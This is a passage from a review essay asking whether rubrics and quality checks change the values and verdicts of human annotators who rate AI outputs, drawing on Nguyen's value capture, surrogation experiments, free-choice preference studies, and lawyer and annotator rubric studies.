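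Scores may also change what people care about because they are easy to explain to others. It can be very hard to explain why an old comedy or a sour cabbage casserole means so much to you, but the institution that designed a score has already removed whatever a stranger wouldn't understand. Nguyen worries that people take this ease as a sign that the score reflects good understanding.

That seems to fit annotation quite well, at least where someone reviews the annotators' critiques. "A has clearer headings" is a safe comment because a reviewer can check it in seconds. "B sees what the question is really about" may be a better comment, but a reviewer is more likely to dispute it. An annotator who writes the safe kind hundreds of times could well start to judge responses by what is easy to check.

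Nguyen's main argument against value capture is that the values people take on may not fit them, though he doesn't argue that capture is always wrong and is undecided about whether it violates autonomy. Drawing on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he suggests that people discover which values suit them by trying them out and noticing whether they feel engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He was much happier once he began looking for elegant climbs and trying to do them with control. Someone who adopts a metric unchanged skips this adjustment. They also can't adjust the metric itself, just as a Fitbit owner has no say in how the device counts steps.

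Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) opens with a case from his own career. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, nobody told him to care about philosophy rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success meant climbing the rankings. He grew so bored with his writing that he nearly left the profession after ten years. Then he ignored the metrics and followed his curiosity. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that capture is reversible. However, Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes him on how to stop: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

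### Using a proxy deliberately

Nguyen's definition of value capture excludes a large group of cases, and many annotators probably belong to that group. Someone might want to be healthier, in a sense they would struggle to put into words, and count steps because counting is easy. After a few months they check whether their body feels any better, and if it doesn't, they try something else. The step count is a proxy, a simple stand-in for what they care about, and they still decide whether to use it, so Nguyen doesn't consider this value capture. He also excludes the case of a future immigration activist who considers a law school's rank alongside what the school would teach.

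An annotator who thinks "the client wants good formatting, so I'll reward it" is applying the rubric without adopting its values. Annotators can't revise the rubric the way someone can give up counting steps, but they can keep it out of their own judgments about what is good. Value capture would require them to let the rubric shape those judgments.

Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker highlights Nguyen's distinction between goals and purposes in games, in a review quoted by Nguyen's publisher, Penguin Random House. A Scrabble player's goal is a high score, but the purpose may be a pleasant evening with friends. The player tries as hard as possible to use the Z during the game but has no special fondness for words with a Z afterwards. An annotator might likewise spend eight hours trying to match a rubric and stop caring about it after work.

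People who start out using a metric deliberately don't always keep doing so. Nguyen, a philosopher who studies metrics, has heard many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit to be healthier or happier and realized years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. He doesn't estimate how often this happens or how long it takes, and the people who told him aren't a random sample.

It can also be difficult to tell the two conditions apart. An annotator who has thought about the rubric's criteria and agrees with them will make the same choices at home as one who has stopped thinking about them. One test would be to show both annotators a case where the criteria plainly fail, such as a travel essay that is clear, accurate and well organized but has no interesting ideas. Someone in control of the proxy should set the criteria aside, while someone captured by it should pick the essay anyway.

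The definition also requires the outside value to dominate. In the earlier model of a partial shift, the rubric outweighs the annotator's own judgment only when λ is above 1/2. A smaller shift could still matter to a company that trains a reward model on many thousands of choices, but it wouldn't be value capture. So a study could find no value capture among annotators who had moved partway toward the rubric.

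### Annotators do the ranking

Espeland and Sauder's findings about law school rankings don't carry over directly to annotators. Their study was about how schools react when their own position is at stake, not about whether compiling a ranking changes the people who compile it. Annotators score pieces of text, so they are closer to the staff of U.S. News, who compile the ranking. The closest match to a law school is the AI model, which the company adjusts until its answers score higher.

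Quality control could still cause reactivity, because annotators can lose work over a low agreement score, just as administrators lost jobs over their numbers. But this gives annotators a reason to care about the score rather than about format. Someone could take great pride in matching the approved answer on 97 percent of gold items and have no opinion about headings. That pride wouldn't make anyone prefer tidier travel essays outside the job, where there is no approved answer to match.

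Quality control could also change the pool of annotators without changing any annotator's preferences. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators prefer answers like A, and 40 prefer answers like B. Each month the employer removes 5 percent of those who prefer A, for ordinary mistakes, and 15 percent of those who prefer B, because their scores differ from the approved ones more often. After six months, about 44 people who prefer A and 15 who prefer B remain, so the share who prefer A has risen from 60 percent to nearly 75 percent. The employer might take the rising agreement as proof that the rubric was right, which would be a self-fulfilling prophecy of the kind Espeland and Sauder describe.

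The prospective law students resemble annotators more than the deans do, because they used somebody else's criteria to judge something other than themselves. They are also Nguyen's clearest case of capture. But the students saw only a finished list and never applied the formula. They also had a personal stake in the result, because employers care where a lawyer studied, so it is hard to separate valuing a school's rank from wanting a job. An annotator gains nothing if answer A beats answer B, beyond keeping the work. The evidence Nguyen describes also comes from online discussions, where the people most concerned about rankings probably post the most.

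Experts who write rubrics may experience what Nguyen calls "value swamping", in which people help to write a shared standard that later dominates their thinking. In a slightly fictionalized example from his own university, humanities professors who wanted to defend their departments agreed on targets for the number and diversity of faculty. They left out creativity, though they may all have cared about it, because nobody could track it over the years. A lawyer who writes a checklist for legal answers faces the same pressure to include only what a stranger could verify. The lawyer has more influence over the checklist than an ordinary annotator does, and perhaps more reason to believe in it afterwards.

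### What works against capture

Annotation work is often too brief and varied for any one rubric to change an annotator's values, especially where every prompt has its own rubric. Someone who checked ten such prompts a day, with ten criteria each, would see 500 criteria in a five-day week and could hardly adopt them all as values. If they adopted anything, it would be what the rubrics have in common, which might be a concern for accuracy or the assumption that a good answer meets many criteria.

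Many annotators also have little attachment to the client. Nguyen's examples of capture mostly involve something the person already cared about, such as their health or their profession. Contractors who rate answers for a company they know only through a gig platform may care only about the pay. The contractor who admitted to choosing at random had not adopted the client's standards. Professionals who rate work in their own field are more at risk of capture because the rubric describes part of their identity, though they probably also have firmer views to begin with.

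Annotators know that somebody else wrote the rubric, but knowing this may protect their own values less than it seems to. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. Merry found that its creators published it with a long report and clearly stated that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments still became intent on improving their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. However, governments care about prestige, which annotators do not gain from a well-formatted answer.

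Annotators also seem to get less of the pleasure of a clear score. A Fitbit shows its owner a running total all day, but AWU-CWA and TechEquity list unclear evaluation metrics among data workers' complaints. An annotator who doesn't know how they are doing gets little of the satisfaction that Nguyen thinks draws people in.

Universities provide some evidence that people can work with numbers for years and keep their own judgment. Espeland points out that departments still read and argue about a candidate's work before they grant tenure, even where the rules also require citation counts. Sauder adds that departments sometimes reach a decision on other grounds and then look for numbers to justify it, because numbers persuade the people higher up. Ossandón and colleagues were speaking from experience as academics, not reporting a study. Departments also spend far more time on a tenure decision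 than annotators can spend on each answer.

For these reasons, full capture is unlikely among ordinary contractors who move between projects. It is much more likely among professionals who spend months using one rubric in a field they care about.

### What each account predicts

The predictions below extend these writers' ideas to rubric scoring. The writers weren't thinking about annotators, and Sauder regards the mechanisms of reactivity more as concepts than as a model. The last row covers annotators who deliberately use the rubric as a proxy, a case Nguyen doesn't count as capture.

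| Account | Paid scores | Private choices after the job | Where the effect should be largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commensuration | Qualities missing from the rubric stop counting | Tastes mostly unchanged, but perhaps a lasting habit of adding up separate points | Rubrics with numerical weights |
| Reactivity | Scores move toward the approved answers | No change in individuals, though the pool of annotators may change | Projects with strict checks and frequent removals |
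| Value capture | Scores match the rubric | Choices still follow the rubric, even if people describe their values as before | Long work on one rubric, with visible scores and written justifications |
| Deliberate use of a proxy | Scores match the rubric | People return to their own standards and drop the rubric where it plainly fails | Annotators with firm views and little attachment to the client |

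Paid scores should move toward the rubric under every account, so varying how strictly the employer checks them would be more informative. If reactivity alone explains the shift, annotators' scores should drift back toward their own views when the checks stop, and their private choices should never have changed. If value capture is also involved, the shift should outlast the checks and appear in material that no employer will see. The value capture account would be hard to defend if people used a single rubric for six months in a field they cared about, and a study large enough to detect even a small λ found no change in their private choices.

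## Do experiments show people replacing a quality with its measure?

Accounting researchers have tested whether managers start to treat a performance measure as if it were what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists have tested whether people's tastes change after they explain a preference or make a choice. Annotators repeatedly use measures, write explanations and make choices, so these experiments are among the closest available evidence on whether rubrics change their values. The experiments find changes, but the accounting ones mostly record what people do while money depends on it, and the changes in taste are usually modest.

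### Paying people by a measure

A company that wants satisfied customers may track a survey score. The survey is bound to miss something, so a manager who treats the score as if it were satisfaction will make some poor decisions. Choi, Hecht and Tayler named this mistake surrogation in *Lost in Translation* (2012). In two experiments, they found people surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal than when it depended on several.

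Choi and colleagues had predicted this from the idea of attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one instead. For example, someone deciding whether customers will be happier might instead judge whether the score will go up. Having several scores presumably makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the goal.

A rubric that scores accuracy, clarity and format measures quality in several ways, which should make annotators less likely to confuse quality with format alone. But the rubric's weights combine the three scores into one total, and employers often judge an annotator's work by a single agreement rate. An annotator could treat either number as the goal.

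Having a say in the strategy also seems to reduce surrogation. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) found less of it among people who had chosen the strategy. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy made no detectable difference unless people also got to choose it. Annotators who discuss a finished rubric in a calibration meeting are similarly deliberating without choosing, so the meeting may do little to stop them from surrogating.

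Experts who write their own rubrics have more control, but they choose the measures, not the strategy as participants in this experiment did. We therefore can't infer from the experiment whether writing a rubric protects experts from surrogation.

A later experiment shows how hard it is to learn about beliefs from this kind of study. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019), 80 workers from Amazon's online task marketplace played the manager of a city water plant and had to pick one of nine new water treatments. All nine kept the water within the acceptable range, but the treatments that saved more money produced lower-quality water. Half of the participants received a fixed sum worth $5 for this task, and the other half received 20 percent of the plant's savings, converted from a play currency.

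On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher choices counted as more surrogation, people on a bonus averaged 6.98 and those on fixed pay averaged 4.56. The standard deviations were 2.32 and 2.47, so Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation) is about 1.0, which is a large effect. Akinyele also told half of each group that the city council was rigid and the other half that it was flexible, but this made no reliable difference (6.03 against 5.58).

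The bonus paid people for making the choice that Akinyele counted as surrogation. Someone who knew that savings aren't the same as good water could still have taken the money, especially as nobody was going to drink the water. To find out whether people's idea of good water treatment had changed, a researcher would have to remove the bonus and ask them to choose again.

The same doubt applies to surrogation more generally. Choi and colleagues define it as acting "as though the measures were the construct of interest," so an experiment can find surrogation without showing that anyone believes the measure is the goal. Under a loose version of this definition, annotators would show surrogation on their first day if they scored an answer higher because the rubric told them to.

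*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* recorded brain activity while people processed phrases naming measures and phrases naming strategic goals. In regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones, the measures produced more activity than the goals. Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that annotators who have to hurry may be more likely to substitute the rubric for quality.

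### Putting a preference into words

Many annotators have to write down why one answer is better than another. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) tested how this kind of explanation affects people's preferences. In the first study, 49 college students judged several brands of strawberry jam. Those who analyzed why they liked or disliked the jams agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't.

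In their second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analyzed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course, which is much closer to using a rubric. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's did.

Wilson and Schooler explain the two results differently. They say analyzing reasons can draw people's attention to the wrong criteria, while rating every attribute can make the options look more alike. On a rubric with ten equally weighted lines, for example, two answers that tie on nine lines and differ by 3 points on the tenth have average scores only 0.3 apart, even if the tenth line matters most. An annotator who weighs every line equally might become less sure which answer is better without coming to prefer the kind the rubric rewards.

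The point of jam is to enjoy it, so people who disagree with an expert about jam aren't necessarily mistaken. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore tested whether people were happy with their own choices. In the study, 43 women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break." About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster. The others wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and, with no experimenter in the room, picked one to keep.

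In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95 percent) took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 (64 percent) who had written down reasons. About 25 days later, a different experimenter reached 40 of the women by phone and asked whether they had hung the poster up, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it now, and how much money they would want for it. The women who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the control group. Calculated from the published test result, Cohen's d is roughly 0.7.

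The proposed mechanism is that people often don't know why they like something, so they give reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words. Someone might be charmed by a Monet but, when asked to explain, find it easiest to mention that some colors are unpleasant and a haystack is a dull subject. They then adopt the opinion those reasons imply.

The women's notes fit this account quite well. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, although the control group hardly wanted those posters. Their later ratings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the attitude their reasons implied. Wilson and colleagues think that once the women had the poster at home, they stopped analyzing it and their original taste returned.

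Women who wrote reasons but still chose a Monet or Van Gogh scored −0.10 on the standardized measure of satisfaction, compared with 0.23 for women in the control group who chose the same kind of poster. This fits less well with the explanation that people became unhappy because their reasons had led them to the wrong poster, since these women should then have been as happy as the control group. Some may have switched from one painter to the other, but the groups are too small to tell. The researchers also had no ratings from before the women wrote their reasons, so they inferred from the control group's preferences that the women had returned to their original tastes.

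This suggests that writing critiques could push annotators toward answer A even without a rubric, and a rubric that lists format gives them a ready-made reason to prefer it. But how people should judge depends on what they are judging. *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* points out that a poster only has to look pleasing, so an immediate reaction is a good guide. It is a poor guide to whether an AI model has given the right dose of a drug, and writing down reasons might well improve that judgment.

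Wilson and colleagues cite several of their own earlier studies in which people changed their attitudes on politics and other subjects after analyzing the reasons for them. These studies make a fluke less likely, but they come largely from one research group, and no independent team seems to have repeated the jam or poster study exactly with a large sample. The poster study had only 43 participants, so its estimate of the size of the effect is very imprecise.

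### Liking what you chose

Annotators also make thousands of choices, and choosing something may make a person like it more. In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice paradigm, in which participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating typically goes up and the rejected item's rating goes down. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something with good points or picked something with bad ones. People reduce it by deciding that their choice was better than they first thought.

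For half a century, psychologists took the widening gap between the two ratings as evidence that choices change preferences. In 2010, Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the gap would widen even if nobody's preferences changed.

Suppose 100 people each rate two posters at 6 out of 10, but every rating is off by a point. Half of them actually like the first poster at 7 and the second at 5, and the other half feel the opposite. Everyone then picks the poster they prefer and rates both again, this time accurately. The chosen poster rises from 6 to 7 and the rejected one falls from 6 to 5, so the gap between them grows by 2 points even though nobody has changed their mind. If people pick the poster they prefer only 80 percent of the time, the average gap still grows by (0.8 × 2) − (0.2 × 2) = 1.2 points.

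This happens because the first ratings gave no evidence of which poster each person preferred, while the choice gives strong evidence. The researcher then uses that choice to decide which poster counts as "chosen" when measuring the change.

An experiment on four-year-olds by Egan, Santos and Bloom had the same problem. Children chose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third they also seemed to like equally. They picked the rejected sticker only 37 percent of the time. When an experimenter gave other children one of the first two stickers, so they rejected nothing, 53 percent then picked the one they hadn't been given over the third. Rejecting a sticker seemed to have made children like it less.

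Chen and Risen explain the mistake with an apple, a banana and a cherry. There are six possible orders of preference. If someone picks the apple over the banana, three likely orders remain: apple-banana-cherry, apple-cherry-banana and cherry-apple-banana. The cherry beats the banana in two of those three, so people with fixed tastes should pick the banana over the cherry about a third of the time, which is close to the 37 percent.

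They then tested their argument on 80 students, who ranked fifteen art prints twice. Half of the students chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the others chose afterwards. Between the two rankings, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places among students who chose first and 1.75 places among those who chose afterwards. The second group's choices can't have caused their shift, because they hadn't made them yet, and the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

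In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would receive the print they chose. The gap grew by 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for those who chose afterwards. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). If it was real, about half of the apparent change came from the choice and half from the artifact.

*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though part of it can be recovered. The experimental results don't depend on the theorem, because the experiments measured the gap before people chose. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) also produced the artifact by simulating people whose preferences never changed.

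Studies that correct for the problem still find an effect, but a smaller one. An earlier meta-analysis had put Cohen's d at 0.61, while Izuma and Murayama got 0.26 when they combined four corrected studies. The best current estimate comes from *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021), which combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. It found a d of 0.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that unpublished studies with null results explained the effect.

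So choosing something probably does make people like it more. The effect may be larger when people are unsure what they like, as *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* reports, which would matter for annotators without settled views. But Izuma and Murayama's simulation also produced larger gaps for difficult choices, so only studies that correct for the artifact can confirm that uncertainty increases the effect.

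### The same artifact in a study of annotators

A simple before-and-after study of annotators could easily find a change in taste that never happened. Suppose 100 new recruits compare a tidy essay with an insightful one. Fifty really prefer each kind, but they pick the kind they prefer only 80 percent of the time. At work, 80 percent of their scores also match their own taste. After some months, they compare essays again, and nobody's taste has changed.

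At the start, 50 recruits pick the insightful essay, but only 40 of them prefer it and the other 10 don't. To find out how many of these 50 changed their preference because of the rubric, a researcher sorts them by which kind of answer they scored higher at work.

| | Scored tidy answers higher at work | Scored insightful answers higher at work |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 16 | 34 |
| Really prefer tidy writing | 8 | 2 |
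| Pick the tidy essay at the end | 8 | 8 |
| Share who appear converted | 50% | 24% |

The people who scored tidy answers higher were more likely to have preferred tidy writing all along. This would make it look, wrongly, as if scoring by the rubric had doubled the rate of conversion.

Companies often do this sorting unintentionally. When they remove annotators who disagree with a rubric that favors tidy answers, mostly people from the left-hand column remain. Even following all 50 would mislead a researcher, because 16 of them (32 percent) pick the tidy essay at the end, and the researcher wouldn't see that an equal number of the other recruits move in the opposite direction.

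The solution is to compare randomly assigned groups, as in the experiment with rubric and holistic raters, and to include everyone who started, even those the employer later removed. Inconsistency then affects both groups equally.

### Choosing by someone else's criterion

Most of these experiments asked people to choose what they liked, but annotators often have to choose what the rubric favors. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* compared the two kinds of choice in 21 people. They chose between faces arbitrarily, so their choices couldn't reveal their real tastes. They later rated the "chosen" face as more attractive than before when the task was to choose the face they preferred, but not when it was to choose the rounder face.

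This agrees with the earlier finding about people who sorted dots by a rule. If both results hold for annotators, holistic rating might change their preferences more than a rubric does. Both experiments were small, though, and neither had participants apply the same rule for months.

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) studied choices that people make for money. Participants first chose between two gambles, one of which was plainly better. The researchers randomly decided whether a particular gamble would be the better or the worse of the pair, so they could control whether people picked it without deceiving them. Participants later chose between that gamble and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse.

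In a large study, people picked the original gamble almost equally often whether they had earlier chosen or rejected it. The researchers committed to their analysis before collecting the data. The study is a useful comparison for gold items, where an annotator picks the approved answer because it pays. Such choices may not make anyone like the approved answer more. However, choosing a plainly better gamble involves no difficult trade-off, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an annotator has to reject an answer they admire.

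### How long the changes last and how far they spread

There is some evidence that choosing something can have a lasting effect on how much people like it. In *When Flexibility Is Stable*, people gave higher pleasantness ratings to odors they had chosen, both ten minutes and a week later. In one experiment, they chose before smelling anything, so their choices couldn't have reflected what they already liked.

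Evidence for longer periods is weaker. Izuma and Murayama raise two doubts about a study that tested people again after three years. People made the comparison choices three years after the first session, when they may have been more or less consistent than before. The study also didn't report a significant difference between the real and comparison choices at that point. In the study of swapped faces described earlier, the effect on attractiveness ratings was gone after two weeks.

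Annotators repeat their task far more often than these participants did, but the little evidence available doesn't show that repetition makes the effects stronger. Wilson and colleagues mention another of their studies, in which people who analyzed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did it once. Four occasions are very few compared with months of daily work, so more repetition might still strengthen the effects.

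These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether the effects transfer to other material. The researchers mostly measured people's opinions of the same posters, odors or faces they had already judged. None of them tested whether a student who had persuaded herself to like a cat poster then began to prefer humorous art in general, let alone a different kind of essay.

The participants were also mostly students or online volunteers, and professionals may react differently. In the poster study, writing down reasons seemed to affect women less if they had taken more art courses. Among those with less training, satisfaction was 0.21 in the control group and −0.54 in the group that gave reasons. Among those with more training, it was 0.14 and −0.02, respectively. The study was too small to confirm this pattern, but Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew a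 lot about politics kept their views after analyzing them, while people who knew little changed theirs. A lawyer who rates legal answers may therefore be harder to influence than a contractor who rates answers on an unfamiliar subject.

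## Does a rubric change the verdicts people give while they use it?

A rubric is unlikely to change what annotators care about if it doesn't change the verdicts they give while using it. Several experiments suggest that rubrics do change verdicts, sometimes by a lot. But verdicts also change when a researcher rewords a question or rearranges the screen, so a changed verdict is weak evidence that a person's values have changed. In some of these experiments, the researchers calculated the verdict from people's answers to smaller questions, so the verdict could change without anyone changing their mind.

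### Lawyers with and without a rubric

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practicing lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience judged AI-written legal work on 30 realistic tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor. For each task, a lawyer received three outputs and either scored each one with a rubric that legal experts had written for that task or picked the better output in each pair. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, and produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons in total.

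To test the methods on outputs of known quality, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write at three levels, telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They then measured how well each method recovered this order with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics.

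These correlations exaggerate how reliable each lawyer was. In a single comparison, lawyers picked the output from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time, and it got the higher rubric score 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. The correlations are much further apart because they pool many lawyers' judgments. An average of 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each is independently right 67 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 93 percent of the time, but pooling helps far less when individual judgments are barely better than chance, as the rubric scores were.

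The table shows how often the pooled judgments on a task put two levels in the intended order.

| Intended order | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |

The rubrics did poorly partly because most of their criteria didn't separate the outputs. On any one criterion, outputs from different levels earned the same points about three quarters of the time, just as answers A and B tie on accuracy and clarity. Excellent outputs outscored intermediate ones only slightly more often than the reverse (14.1 percent of all cases against 10.5). The rubrics also seem to have covered the six qualities unevenly. Of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, 67 matched one of the six, mostly completeness. A lawyer who noticed better judgment or more nuance may often have had no criterion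 for rewarding it.

### What the lawyers were recognizing

Yang and colleagues set the quality levels in advance because defining quality by what experts preferred in comparisons would have guaranteed that comparisons won. But an AI model that tries to be more thorough also writes more. The excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the longer output was the "better" one in 99.3 percent of the comparisons. A lawyer who just liked long answers would have matched the intended order almost perfectly.

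The researchers therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, but replaced the weaker output in each pair with a new one, written to the same lower standard but longer than the excellent output. The lawyers preferred the excellent output 43.7 percent of the time, down from 70.3 percent originally.

A simple calculation shows how much of the original result went with length. Suppose being longer adds L percentage points to the excellent output's share, being shorter subtracts L, and all the other differences add Q. Then

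50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. About two thirds of the excellent outputs' original advantage of 20.3 points went with length. The remaining third is a loose estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 57 percent. Length may not be a pure bias either, because a longer legal memo can contain more useful analysis.

The study shows that the method affected the lawyers' verdicts. Their comparisons usually favored the longer, fuller output, but their rubric scores hardly did. The study doesn't establish that comparisons are a better guide to legal quality.

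The rubric may not have caused the difference. Lawyers using a rubric scored each output separately, while lawyers making comparisons saw two side by side. Psychologists have known since 1971 that people may choose A over B and still give B the higher number, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out. Yang and colleagues had no group that gave each output one overall score without criteria, so their study can't separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of scoring.

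The gap between the methods was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years of experience. Their comparisons matched the intended order 55.7 percent of the time, and their rubric scores did so 50.6 percent of the time. Perhaps long answers impressed these lawyers less, but there were only seven lawyers in the group.

### Who wrote the rubric

A small study in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the rubric's effect, because the task stayed the same and only the criteria changed. Two experienced annotators chose the better of two AI responses for 100 pairs. They agreed with the established human preference on 92 percent of the pairs when they used rubrics written by people, but on only 61 percent when they used rubrics written by Google's Gemini. Guessing would give 50 percent.

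At least 31 percent of their verdicts must therefore have differed between the two conditions, so the annotators can't always have decided first and consulted the rubric afterwards. One of the study's examples shows how a rubric can reverse a verdict. A user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be after 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model-written rubric checks the arithmetic and so favors a response that assumes 3 percent and calculates a figure.

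The study had only two annotators, so we can't know how other people would respond to the same rubrics. The researchers also chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Criteria probably matter less when one response is obviously better.

The study also didn't test the annotators without a rubric, so the good rubrics may have helped them, the bad ones may have misled them, or both. It did run that test on AI judges. Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.4 percent with no rubric, 58.0 percent with one it wrote itself and 85.3 percent with a human-written one. For that model, the gap between the two rubrics came almost entirely from the human-written one helping. People might rely less than the model on a bad rubric, though, when they can see that it misses the point.

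### Checking features and judging the whole

People using a rubric usually judge whether an output has certain features, which can differ from judging whether it is good. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar difference with four made-up rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs and an online forum's rules about comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

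The researchers collected judgments of 2,000 photos or comments for each rule. For each item, 20 people who hadn't seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present. If a person ticked any feature, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another 20 people saw the rule and said whether the item broke it, then gave their reasons.

People found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly than when they checked features, though logically the two methods should agree. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The gap remained when the researchers told the people checking features what the judgments were for, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office or school.

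Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistaken verdict could harm someone. A labeler might tick "large" for a medium-sized dog but hesitate to say its owner has broken the rules. Annotators might similarly be more willing to tick a fault in an AI answer than to say the answer deserves a low score.

Part of the gap could also come from errors adding up across features. Someone who wrongly ticks each of three features 5 percent of the time, independently, will wrongly flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, of the acceptable items, compared with 5 percent for someone who makes a single overall judgment with the same error rate. A rubric with many penalties could lower scores in the same way, even if annotators were no more critical than before.

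For a sample of the items, the researchers also varied whether people judged the violation before or after going through the features. They found no significant difference, which suggests that checking criteria one at a time needn't change a person's overall opinion. If that is also true of annotators, a rubric total could differ from an annotator's opinion simply because a formula produced the total. But the rules in this study were very simple, and a long rubric might influence people more.

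The gap carried over into AI models, whatever its cause. Models trained on the feature answers found more violations than people did when judging directly. This reduced their accuracy about as much as discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, asked 307 people to look at 100 photos of building entrances and say whether each was barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. They varied how precisely the instructions defined "barrier-free".

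One group received a broad standard, which said only that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help. Another received precise rules. The entrance had to be free of steps, a doorstep or curb could be no higher than 2 centimeters, and any ramp had to have a handrail. A third group received incomplete rules, which left out the 2-centimeter limit and the handrail requirement. The instructions stayed on the screen throughout.

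People given the precise rules gave the right answer 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for the incomplete rules and 74.9 percent for the standard. But the researchers had decided the right answers by applying the precise rules. They counted a ramp without a handrail as a barrier, although many people would expect a wheelchair user to manage a gentle one alone. Someone who judged sensibly by the standard could therefore be marked wrong under a rule they had never seen.

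The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The groups differed only slightly on entrances that the rules accepted. On entrances that the rules rejected, people with the precise rules were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people with the standard. Laux and colleagues reply that they based the rules on German building codes, and that varied opinions aren't desirable when the question is whether a disabled person can get into a building. That is a good reason to use the rules, but it doesn't show that people with the standard were wrong by their own criteria. The experiment is stronger evidence that precise criteria change verdicts than that they improve them.

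A bonus for accuracy mattered much less than the instructions. Half of the participants could earn £3 on top of their £4.50 base payment if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were right. Their accuracy was 80.1 percent, against 78.2 percent for the others. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only among people with the precise rules, presumably because the others didn't know what the researchers would count as right. Checking annotators' work may therefore do little to align their scores until they have learned what the employer counts as right.

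Laux and colleagues also suggest that people who start with a broad standard may turn it into a simple rule of their own. Someone might decide after twenty photos that any visible step means no. All the groups became faster as they went on, which fits this idea, though practice alone would have the same effect. If holistic raters also invent private rules, the experiment proposed earlier would compare rubric raters with people who have criteria too. It could still show whether people had moved toward the particular criteria in the employer's rubric.

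### Different verdicts from the same criteria

Verdicts can also change without new criteria. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving safely and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of a car driving legally, faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

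People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen safe driving did (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that if we drew one person at random from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious. Those who had seen the crash had a lower opinion of the car, and it's a bad idea to teach a fast maneuver to a car that can't perform it reliably. They probably didn't care more about safety than before. Their lower opinion of the car is the changed belief described earlier, and it produced different training data without any apparent change in values.

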